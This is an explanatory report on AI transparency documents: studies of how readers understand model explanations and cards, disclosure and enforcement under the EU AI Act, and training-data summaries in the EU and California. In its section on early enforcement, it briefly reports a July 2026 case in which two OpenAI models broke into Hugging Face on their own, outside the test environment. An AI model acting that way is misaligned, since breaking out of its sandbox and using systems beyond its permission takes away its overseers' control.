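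A much narrower display gave a much better result. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians on a sepsis tool's screen. SHAP values show how much each item of a patient's data contributed to the tool's result. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, or 98 percent. They reported that the values had improved their understanding in all 240, including the five they got wrong.

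These clinicians read a few scores about one patient at a time, in their own field. Their task was also easier than judging whether to trust the tool. A tool can weigh a patient's data exactly as the screen shows and still be wrong about the patient. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that both nurses and emergency physicians who worked with a different tool, Sepsis Watch, said they lacked the knowledge to assess whether its model was valid.

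### Confident misreading

Readers can also understand everything in front of them and then infer something that isn't there. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with 200 crowd workers in the UK, 79 percent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning algorithms. Each participant saw four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease:

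- a bar chart of how important each factor, such as glucose level, was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's result would change if two of the factors changed
- a "counterfactual", which stated the smallest change that would give the person a different result
- the model itself, as a diagram or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. From the explanation, they could determine whether only one of the statements was true or false. For example, the bar chart might show that glucose was the most important factor, but it did not show whether a higher value of any factor raised or lowered the predicted risk. Someone who agreed that higher insulin would raise the risk was therefore relying on their own imagination or general knowledge.

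When the explanation contained the answer, participants were right 85 percent of the time with the map, 68 percent with the bar chart, 53 percent with the counterfactual and 50 percent with the model itself. They noticed that the answer was missing at most 39 percent of the time, with the counterfactual, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among three options.

People who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not, but only on questions that the explanation could settle. On the other questions, people who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits. This reversal was statistically significant for the bar chart and for the model itself, but not for the other two explanations.

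Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they are most likely to misinterpret. Participants understood the model least, but they read too much into it about as often as they did with the map and the bar chart, with no significant difference. Individuals who understood more were also not significantly worse at spotting what was missing. A safer conclusion is that making an explanation clear does not stop people from reading too much into it. Each type of explanation also had its own pair of questions, and some pairs may have been harder than others.

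The experiment did not use model cards or FactSheets, but readers of those could easily make the same mistake. A buyer who reads that a vendor requires human review might infer that the reviewers catch biased decisions. *Evaluation Cards* warns of a related error, that developers may present thorough reporting of a test as evidence that the test itself was good. Its designers interviewed 12 technical and policy specialists who work with test results. The coalition's checks for completeness could mislead city buyers in the same way.

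### The text, the reader and the circumstances

Most of these studies make it hard to tell whether the document or the reader was at fault. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) made this easier by having each of its 235 US participants read a one-page card about one AI system and a full report about another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates. After each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

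| Readers | Average grade with the report | Average grade with the card |
|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 |

Members of the public using the card wrote better emails than compliance experts using the report. Across all participants, the card raised the average grade from 2.12 to 3.33, and people finished faster with it. Self-rated expertise made no significant difference to the grades.

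Bogucka and colleagues designed the card they tested, which is one reason to discount the result somewhat. Another is that their grading rewarded emails that covered data, risks, benefits and mitigations, which are also the card's main topics. They graded how well people argued from a document, not whether those people understood its facts correctly. Some participants thought the card too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues do not want cards to replace full reports where a company must prove compliance.

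Better writing can only help so much, because some readers lack the vocabulary. In *Quantifying the AI readiness gap*, an assessment of AI literacy among people who work in radiation oncology, participants scored lowest on technical terms and on how models work. Training can address this fairly easily, since workshops proved about as effective as formal degrees, but it can't supply facts that the developer left out. *Evaluation Cards* reports that three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the same mathematics test ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent, and that 95 percent of all published results for the model lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat them. Even an expert could not fully explain such a gap from the published information.

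Readers also have little time. One analyst in the study by Crisan and colleagues would "lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if finding a fact took too much effort. The compliance experts who worked from the full report spent an average of about ten minutes reading it and writing their email. No one could get far into a 150-page system card in either amount of time. A summary at the top would help, and several of the experts whom Crisan and colleagues consulted asked for one.

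Finally, some readers understand a document but can do little about it. A city official may see that an answer about training data is empty. If the company that built the underlying model holds the missing facts, the official can reject the product, but competing products may use the same model. Some vendors suggested adding standard answers for common models to the form because "everyone is using GPT". That would save vendors work but would not give a city any facts the model's developer withholds.

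### Reading with an AI assistant

Many people now ask a chatbot about a long document instead of reading it. *Restructure This* (2026) offers some evidence on how well this works, though its documentation was for software projects rather than AI models. Fourteen newcomers to a project each attempted three tasks. Seven had the ordinary documentation and could use ChatGPT, which they all did. The other seven had only a visual guide that presented the material step by step.

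The group with ChatGPT failed 8 of its 21 attempts (38 percent), and the group with the guide failed one. People using ChatGPT struggled to write precise prompts and received incomplete or false answers. The assistant did not make up for badly organised documents, at least for these seven people. The experiment cannot show whether ChatGPT helped or hurt, because no group used the ordinary documentation without an assistant.

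Assistants may have more effect on how readers feel than on how well they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts about a model's workings, with and without an AI-written explanation. On a five-point scale, the explanations raised people's sense of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. But people rated their own understanding, and the crowd workers who misread the disease models were often the more confident ones. An assistant would do harm if it made readers more confident without making them more accurate.

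A chatbot also cannot supply information that a vendor has withheld. One vendor described its training data on the FactSheet as "collected with proprietary methods". A chatbot could help a busy official by pointing out that this does not identify the data, but it could only guess what the data were.

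## The EU AI Act: who receives which document

A city official who gets an empty answer about training data can only ask the vendor again or buy something else. The EU AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, gives some outsiders a right to an answer, but the documents they get depend on who they are. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, and for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It calls the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market the "provider", and an organisation that uses a system, such as a bank, the "deployer".

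The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces them, has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

### Documents for general-purpose models

*Article 53* sets out the basic duties in the European Commission's current text. A provider must write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give a different set of information to downstream providers, the companies that build their own systems on the model. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. The provider also needs a policy for complying with copyright law, but Article 53 does not require it to publish the policy.

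*Annex XI* (in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act) lists the minimum contents of the documentation for authorities, and *Annex XII* (in the European Commission's copy) lists those for downstream providers. Until a European standard exists, companies can use a Code of Practice to demonstrate that they comply. Those that do not sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its Model Documentation Form combines the entries for authorities and downstream providers in one document and marks who should receive each, following the division in the annexes.

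| Information | Authorities, on request | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, use policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | No | Yes | No |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated them | Yes | Yes | Summary of training content |
| Number of data points, and checks for bias and unsuitable sources | Yes | No | No |
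| Training methods and reasons for the main design choices | Yes | No | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No | No |
| Test results | Yes | No | No |

"No" means only that Article 53 and the annexes do not list the item for that reader. A provider may disclose more, and many do in their system cards.

The EU AI Act is unusual among disclosure laws in setting a standard of comprehension. Article 53 requires the information for downstream providers to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII does not list test results, the most obvious evidence of a model's limitations, but a provider may have to include some to meet the general standard. A downstream provider can also run its own tests, since it has access to the model.

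Downstream providers are less able to check claims about where training data came from. A European company like the FactSheet vendors who built on GPT-4 can now insist on a description of the data's type and provenance. But Article 53 gives it no right to the data or to a list of every source, and the model's provider can withhold trade secrets. If the provider answers "public web pages, filtered for quality", the company will struggle to show that this description is inadequate.

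Authorities learn much more, but they still receive the provider's own description. For example, a provider must state how many data points it used but need not attach the data. If it does not know how much energy the training consumed, it may base the figure on the computing power used. Article 53 lets the Commission set measurement methods, particularly for computing power and energy, so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable".

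### Systemic risk and open models

Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models could do harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations).

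*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the provider of such a model to test it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The provider's technical documentation must describe the tests in detail, including their criteria and results.

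Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires the provider to publish any of this. The long accounts of safety tests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards therefore go well beyond what the articles guarantee the public. If a company cut its next card to two pages, the AI Office could still demand the full test results, but a journalist could not.

Providers of open-source models need not write the documentation for authorities or downstream providers if anyone may use, modify and share the model and they publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They must still publish a summary of the training data, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

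This exchange works well for claims about a model's behaviour, because anyone with suitable computers can test the published weights. It works much worse for claims about the model's origin, because the weights contain no list of the training data and the exemption removes the duty to keep a fuller description ready for the authorities. The Commission can still demand particular facts it needs to assess compliance, but a small developer may have to reconstruct records it was never required to write.

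### Documents for high-risk systems

The hypothetical company that sells loan-scoring software to banks would come under the high-risk rules, since the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The company would have to write technical documentation that demonstrates its compliance and gives authorities the information they need to assess it. But under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the company would assess its own compliance, with no outside certifier. The first outsider to read the documentation could therefore be a regulator, and a regulator might never request it.

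The bank would get instructions for use, which Article 13 of the Act requires to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. The instructions must state the level of accuracy found in testing and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues asked for much the same in model cards, but the Act makes this disclosure a legal duty and requires the information to be correct.

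A member of the public could read the instructions too. *Article 71* of the Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems, and *Annex VIII* requires providers to enter each system's purpose, a concise description of its inputs and operating logic, a declaration that the system complies with the law, and the instructions for use. A rejected loan applicant could therefore see the same accuracy figures as the bank, which is more than the Act gives the public about any general-purpose model.

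However, a loan applicant may not know which database entry to read, because a private bank does not have to register the systems it uses. Only public bodies do, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database. The declaration of compliance for a loan scorer is the provider's own statement. For police and migration systems, providers do not submit the instructions, and only certain authorities can see the entries.

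Some providers will decide that their system is not high-risk even though it falls in a listed area, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must still register the system and name the exemption they rely on, but since July 2026 they no longer have to summarise their reasons. Outsiders can therefore see that a provider claims an exemption but have no information to judge the claim by.

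National authorities can inspect a system's data as well as read its documentation. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's text, the authority for a bank's loan scorer would normally be the financial supervisor. When the supervisor's work requires it, the provider must give the supervisor full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. The supervisor could then search the training data for private email, which no customer could do, but it would still have to establish that the provider had handed over all the training data.

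Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and have found that tests and audits based on the data and documents are not enough. Testing first makes sense for the claim that men and women with the same finances get the same score, because paired applications are better evidence than code. The EU's general rules on product inspection, which Article 74 extends to AI, also let authorities acquire a product under a cover identity and examine it.

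If the system runs on another company's general-purpose model, the vendor may lack the facts the authority needs. *Article 75*, in the European Commission's text, lets the authority ask the AI Office for them, and the office must supply within 30 days whatever it considers relevant. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documents through the national authority when their work requires them.

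Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, the rejected applicant also has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively.

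An explanation could help an applicant notice that the bank had used the wrong salary. It could not show that women get lower scores than men, because it covers only the decision about that applicant. The bank also has to rely largely on what the provider tells it about the system.

### The postponement

The high-risk rules were due to apply to systems such as loan scorers from August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect a few days before that date and delayed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation has no separate new date, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which the Omnibus postponed.

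The high-risk rules will cover a system put on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore use a loan scorer released in 2027 for years without anyone having to write these documents for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their designs change.

In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers justify the changes by citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for AI supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the digital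 rights network EDRi, calls the law a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply" and argues that it emboldens industry lobbying.

The case for delaying documents meant for authorities is fairly good, since they are of little use where no authority is ready to read them. But it doesn't explain why the Omnibus also removed from the public database the grounds on which companies claim exemptions. A company doesn't need a technical standard to write a few sentences on why it thinks its product is not high-risk.

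### Powers to ask and to test

The AI Office can already use its powers over general-purpose models. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider had to write and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. In the request, the Commission must state the purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider remains responsible for answers its lawyers give on its behalf.

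The fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request is also punishable. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to be accurate that they lack when they write a voluntary card. A mistake like the one in Anthropic's first card for Claude Opus 4.5 could lead to a fine if it appeared in an answer to the AI Office.

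Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information "the foundation of the enforcement architecture", because the Office cannot assess compliance without reliable facts. But a request produces the company's own account. To verify a claim about a model's behaviour, the Office has to test the model. *Article 92*, in the text published by the European Commission, allows it to do so.

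The Office can evaluate a model to assess compliance if the answers it received are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from one of the most capable models. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may appoint independent experts and demand access through an API (an interface for sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs) or by other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not mention weights, though "further appropriate technical means" may be broad enough to include them. An API alone would give the experts only black-box access.

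The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of many finished AI systems, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. For these systems, the Office's officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. They can enter only premises in the EU, however, and many leading developers do most of their work in the United States. For records kept there, the Office would have to rely on remote inspections, orders and the threat of fines, which can reach 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

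### Trade secrets and complaints

Authorities will keep most of what they learn confidential. *Article 78*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. EU trade-secret law provides exceptions for some disclosures that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

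Companies would have much less reason to cooperate without this confidentiality rule. A vendor that hesitates to reveal its "edge" on a public form might reveal it to a regulator bound to secrecy. But the rule means that an outside researcher usually cannot repeat the regulator's work. If an authority searches a training set, finds no private email and deletes its copy, nobody can later examine that copy with a better search tool.

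Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain in writing to the relevant authority. *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the authority takes complaints into account in its surveillance work. This does not give complainants a right to have their complaints investigated.

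高 describes three channels that the AI Office has opened itself. The first takes public complaints about the AI systems that the Office supervises. The second is for downstream providers who think a model's provider has failed in its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. The third lets people who work with AI providers report suspected breaches confidentially. This third channel may prove the most useful for claims about origin and process, because employees can know what data a company used or whether a test took place, while a customer who sees only the public summary will rarely have grounds for suspicion.

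### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office as very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

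These are early steps, and sending questions does not show that anyone has checked the answers. The confidentiality rule covers the replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company sent a thorough technical file or a polished version of its system card.

A case from July 2026 shows how much the AI Office depends on what companies tell it. OpenAI confirmed that month that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the Office to use its powers more actively. Providers of models with systemic risk already had to report serious incidents, but the Office could not yet fine them for failing to do so. It can now, but it must first find out about the unreported incident.

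It is uncertain whether the Office has the staff for this. The Omnibus requires that the Office receive "adequate resources", but gives no figure and leaves the money to the normal EU budget. It also adds a large class of AI systems to the Office's work. The Office can recover enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on those systems, but this would not cover routine checks that find nothing wrong.

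### Verification on the public's behalf

Defenders of the Act can argue that the public does not need to see the documents. Few people could assess a model's technical file, and publishing it might help competitors or attackers. A regulator with experts, legal powers and a duty of secrecy can check the company's claims for everyone, as health inspectors check restaurant kitchens for diners in Los Angeles.

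This is a good argument, especially for claims about origin and process, because researchers cannot search a private training set or demand dated records of a safety test. For these claims, the Act lets the regulator rather than the company choose the questions, which no voluntary card can do.

But Los Angeles diners also know that an inspector has visited, and can see the result in the window. The Act provides nothing similar for general-purpose models. The public cannot tell from a provider's website whether the AI Office has read the technical documentation, let alone tested any of it. The rules are better for the AI systems that the Office supervises, because the Omnibus requires it to publish its compliance decisions, with the company's name and the main content. This appears to include decisions to close a case for lack of grounds. Readers would still have to take the Office's word,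 rather than the developer's, on whether a system complies.

The other difficulty is how often regulators will test what companies tell them. The FDA had the power to test food labels but stopped taking random samples. Article 92 does not provide for random tests of ordinary general-purpose models. The Office may evaluate one only when the information it has requested is insufficient, so a company that gives a false answer that looks complete could avoid the test that would expose it. The Office can also test the most capable models to investigate systemic risks. It would have to work fast because a new version can soon replace the one under test, as with OpenAI's Astra.

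Companies risk a fine for lying, so a regulator's power to verify a claim is some reason to believe it, but it is much weaker evidence than an actual check. Until the AI Office reports what it has checked, the public can't tell which claims have been verified. Someone who wants to know what went into a general-purpose model has to start with the training-data summary, the only document that Article 53 makes public.

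## Training-data summaries in the EU and California

Suppose an illustrator who has posted drawings on a personal website since 2015 wants to know whether OpenAI used one of them to train GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has published two documents about the model's training data, a seven-page summary for the EU and a statement of about 270 words for California. Both describe the data in general terms without listing individual works.

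The EU summary follows a three-part template that providers of all general-purpose models must use, including open-source ones. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights.

The first part identifies the provider and the model and lists the types of content in the training data. The provider states the amount of each type by ticking one of three broad ranges. For images, these are under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and over 1 billion.

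The middle part covers the data sources, and the detail required varies by source. A provider must name large public datasets. For licensed data, it need only say that it has licences and which types of content they cover, since the rightsholders already know about the deals. It must name other private datasets only if their existence is public knowledge. If it used a crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them), it must name the crawler, describe its behaviour, give the dates of collection and summarise the most relevant domain names. It must also describe any data from its own users and any synthetic data (content generated by an AI model).

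The last part deals with processing. The provider explains how it respected rightsholders who had opted out, and how it removed illegal content.

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems released since 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets on the developer's website, but sets no standard form. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the twelve topics from a court order:

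1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
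9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data
11. when it first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data

A developer can answer five of these (5 to 8, and 12) with a yes or no. If the answer to the fifth is yes, the illustrator learns that the data includes some copyrighted material, which is true of almost any large collection of web pages.

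### Following one drawing

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticks the box for more than 1 billion images and says that some came from publicly available sources. The drawing could therefore be among them, and it could have got there in several ways.

The crawler is the easiest to investigate. OpenAI identifies it as GPTBot, publishes its internet addresses, and says it is designed to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may copy. An illustrator who has kept the website's access logs can search them for GPTBot. A logged request for the drawing would show that OpenAI fetched it, but not that it passed filtering and was used in training. OpenAI's stated collection period doesn't narrow the search, because it runs from roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and includes everything the illustrator has posted.

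OpenAI names no domains in its training-data summary, only categories such as "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". The main text of the European Commission's notice asks for information about domains in "summarised narrative form", but a footnote describes a list of the top 10 percent of domains, ranked by how much content the provider scraped from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or the top 1,000. Either list would probably leave out a personal website, because the ranking favours sites with a lot of content.

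The drawing could also have come from someone else's dataset. OpenAI names only one public dataset, a web archive called Common Crawl, from which it says it took text. It mentions other public datasets that pair images with text but does not name them. It says private datasets from third parties span "a diverse set of domains and contexts", a description too broad to show whether the drawing is among them. Finally, a fan could have uploaded the drawing to ChatGPT. OpenAI may train on what individuals upload unless they opt out, and only the fan could opt out for that upload.

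OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* adds very little information. It covers all of the company's systems at once and says that they learned from "trillions of tokens" (a token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word). It also says that some of the data "may be protected by copyright". The statute requires developers to disclose whether they bought or licensed their datasets, but OpenAI says only that it partners with third parties to access data.

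The dates are more interesting because a reader can compare them with other records. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but told Europeans that its crawled data go back to about 2013. It also told Californians that it first used its datasets in 2021, although it released GPT-3 in 2020. Both differences may be innocent. The earlier material could come from crawls others ran for OpenAI, and the 2021 date could refer only to systems the California law covers. OpenAI does not explain either difference, and outsiders have no way to determine the reasons.

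An illustrator worried about xAI's Grok would do no better, because xAI's California statement also names broad groups of data, including public internet data and third-party material, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Popular AI thinks a summary can give an illustrator a dataset and a collection period to check. That is the most the law could be expected to produce, and OpenAI's California statement gives only the period.

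The illustrator could ask OpenAI whether it scraped a particular domain and used its content. The European Commission recommends that providers answer such requests from rightsholders, but this is voluntary, and OpenAI mentions no such service in the Astra summary. The illustrator could also complain to the AI Office, which can order a provider to correct its summary and can fine it, but will not check whether the provider used a specific work.

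### Grading the summaries

The Astra summary is fairly typical. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these summaries on 242 metrics. Each metric is a question about one piece of information, such as whether the provider gives its name or whether it gives contact details.

Each metric belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a score for transparency, while accessibility and comprehension make up a score for usefulness. An evaluator gives each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. Important metrics carry more weight, and those that do not apply drop out. In effect, the score for a group of metrics is

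score = Σ(weight × mark) / Σ(weight)

If a provider half answers a question with a weight of 3 and fully answers one with a weight of 1, it scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5 percent.

In January 2026 the team searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. The duty to publish had applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The team found four summaries from other developers. It also graded a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act.

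| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft lost marks for missing sections and for answers that did not address the question. When asked whether it had used public data, it replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft may not have intended the document as an EU summary, so its score is weak evidence of how it responds to the law. The other four scores show that developers, including small organisations, can fill in the template well.

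These percentages are less precise than they look. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of eight section scores, but Apertus's section scores for transparency average 95.2 percent, not the published 92.9. The difference may arise because the published totals give longer sections more weight. Both methods rank the five documents in the same order. One researcher graded each document and a second then checked the grades with the first, so their complete agreement is weaker evidence that the grades are reliable than agreement between two people working separately would be.

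A high score also does not mean that a summary is true. "Correctness" is one of the six qualities, but the evaluators did not check the documents against the training data. Bria AI stated that it had trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. It scored 100 percent for transparency on scraped data, and would have received the same score if its statement were false.

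### What companies published once fines were possible

All six companies missing in January have since published summaries, some of them just before the AI Office gained the power to fine. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before that power took effect, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The threat of a fine seems to have prompted the companies to publish, after a year in which the legal duty to do so was not enforced.

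It did much less for the content of the summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which includes two of the same researchers, reported mostly C grades for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers used common datasets such as Common Crawl without saying which version. Common Crawl publishes dated collections, so anyone who knew the version could look up which pages were in it.

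The wording was also vague. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. Someone who later found newer data or unfiltered content could not show that either statement was false.

The summaries were also hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab found some companies' pages almost by accident, and OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation. Google covered whole model families in one document, even where the models differed significantly in their training. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which showed some of the differences between models.

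The lab's live tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries, of which it has graded 64. Here are some of the grades, on a scale from A+ to F:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Adobe | Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
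| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Midjourney | Image and video models | D | D+ |

Midjourney makes image models, so the illustrator would probably care about its summary more than most, but that summary has one of the lowest grades on the list. Adobe also makes image models and did considerably better, which suggests that a developer can write a useful summary for this kind of model.

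The lab could not find summaries for 46 more models that it thinks need them, including OpenAI's video model Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. The list is preliminary, and some entries depend on legal questions, such as whether GPT-5.6 Sol is different enough from GPT-5.6 Luna to need its own summary. The list also includes four Granite models from IBM, which ranked first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company that is very open in general may still not publish a summary in the required form.

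### From description to access

Even with better answers to the template's questions, the illustrator could not find out whether a particular drawing was in the training data, because the template requires only descriptions. Shen and colleagues divide data disclosure into two levels. At the lower level, a developer describes either the dataset itself (its size, sources and processing) or the supply chain behind it (licences, consent, vendors and the people who labelled the data).

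At the higher level, outsiders get one of three forms of access to the data. With membership access, they submit an item, such as a web page or a book, and learn whether it is in the training set. Subset access provides part of the data, such as a sample. Full access provides everything the developer used for training, validation and testing.

Shen and colleagues then match each purpose of data transparency with the least disclosure that could serve it. The table lists some of these pairings and what makes each disclosure hard to check.

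| Purpose | Least disclosure needed | Difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a product that does not use personal data | Description of the data | Users cannot test the whole dataset |
| Learn whether the data include one's own name or likeness | Membership access | A model may reveal nothing about data it learned from |
| Learn whether the data include one's copyrighted work | Membership access | Checking the answer requires the data |
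| Confirm that the developer had licences | Description of the supply chain | Regulators may depend on complaints from data owners |
| Judge whether the data represent a population | A large random sample, or all the data | Outsiders must establish that the developer trained on these data |
| Choose a product whose data workers got fair pay | Description of the supply chain | Consumers have no way to check |

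The EU and California mostly require descriptions of training data, which are more useful to a customer with a general preference than to a person with a specific grievance. Membership access would suit the illustrator and need not reveal the rest of the dataset, but it would be costly to provide, and Shen and colleagues warn that it could expose parts of a company's training methods.

Someone would also have to define what counts as a match. A search for the exact image file would miss a cropped, resized or recoloured copy of the drawing, and a search for identical strings of words would miss a translation or paraphrase. Under a narrow definition, a developer could truthfully answer "no" even if it had trained the model on a close copy. Outsiders also couldn't tell a false "no" from a true one, because they would have only the developer's word.

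As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would let copyright owners sue a developer for at least $1,000 per violation if it failed to give them a required notification or list of materials. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He pointed to the company's growing collaboration with rightsholders, such as its contract with the Associated Press. Such contracts help large publishers far more than individual illustrators, who are unlikely to get one.

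The illustrator could also sue for copyright infringement, since a court can order a company to disclose more than the public summary. Shen and colleagues cite a US ruling that let data owners inspect a developer's training data. But the court must still judge whether the disclosure is complete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing about magazines that Meta had used for training. Meta had identified only nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge could see that the number was suspiciously low but could not tell which issues were missing.

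### Why testing the model cannot prove absence

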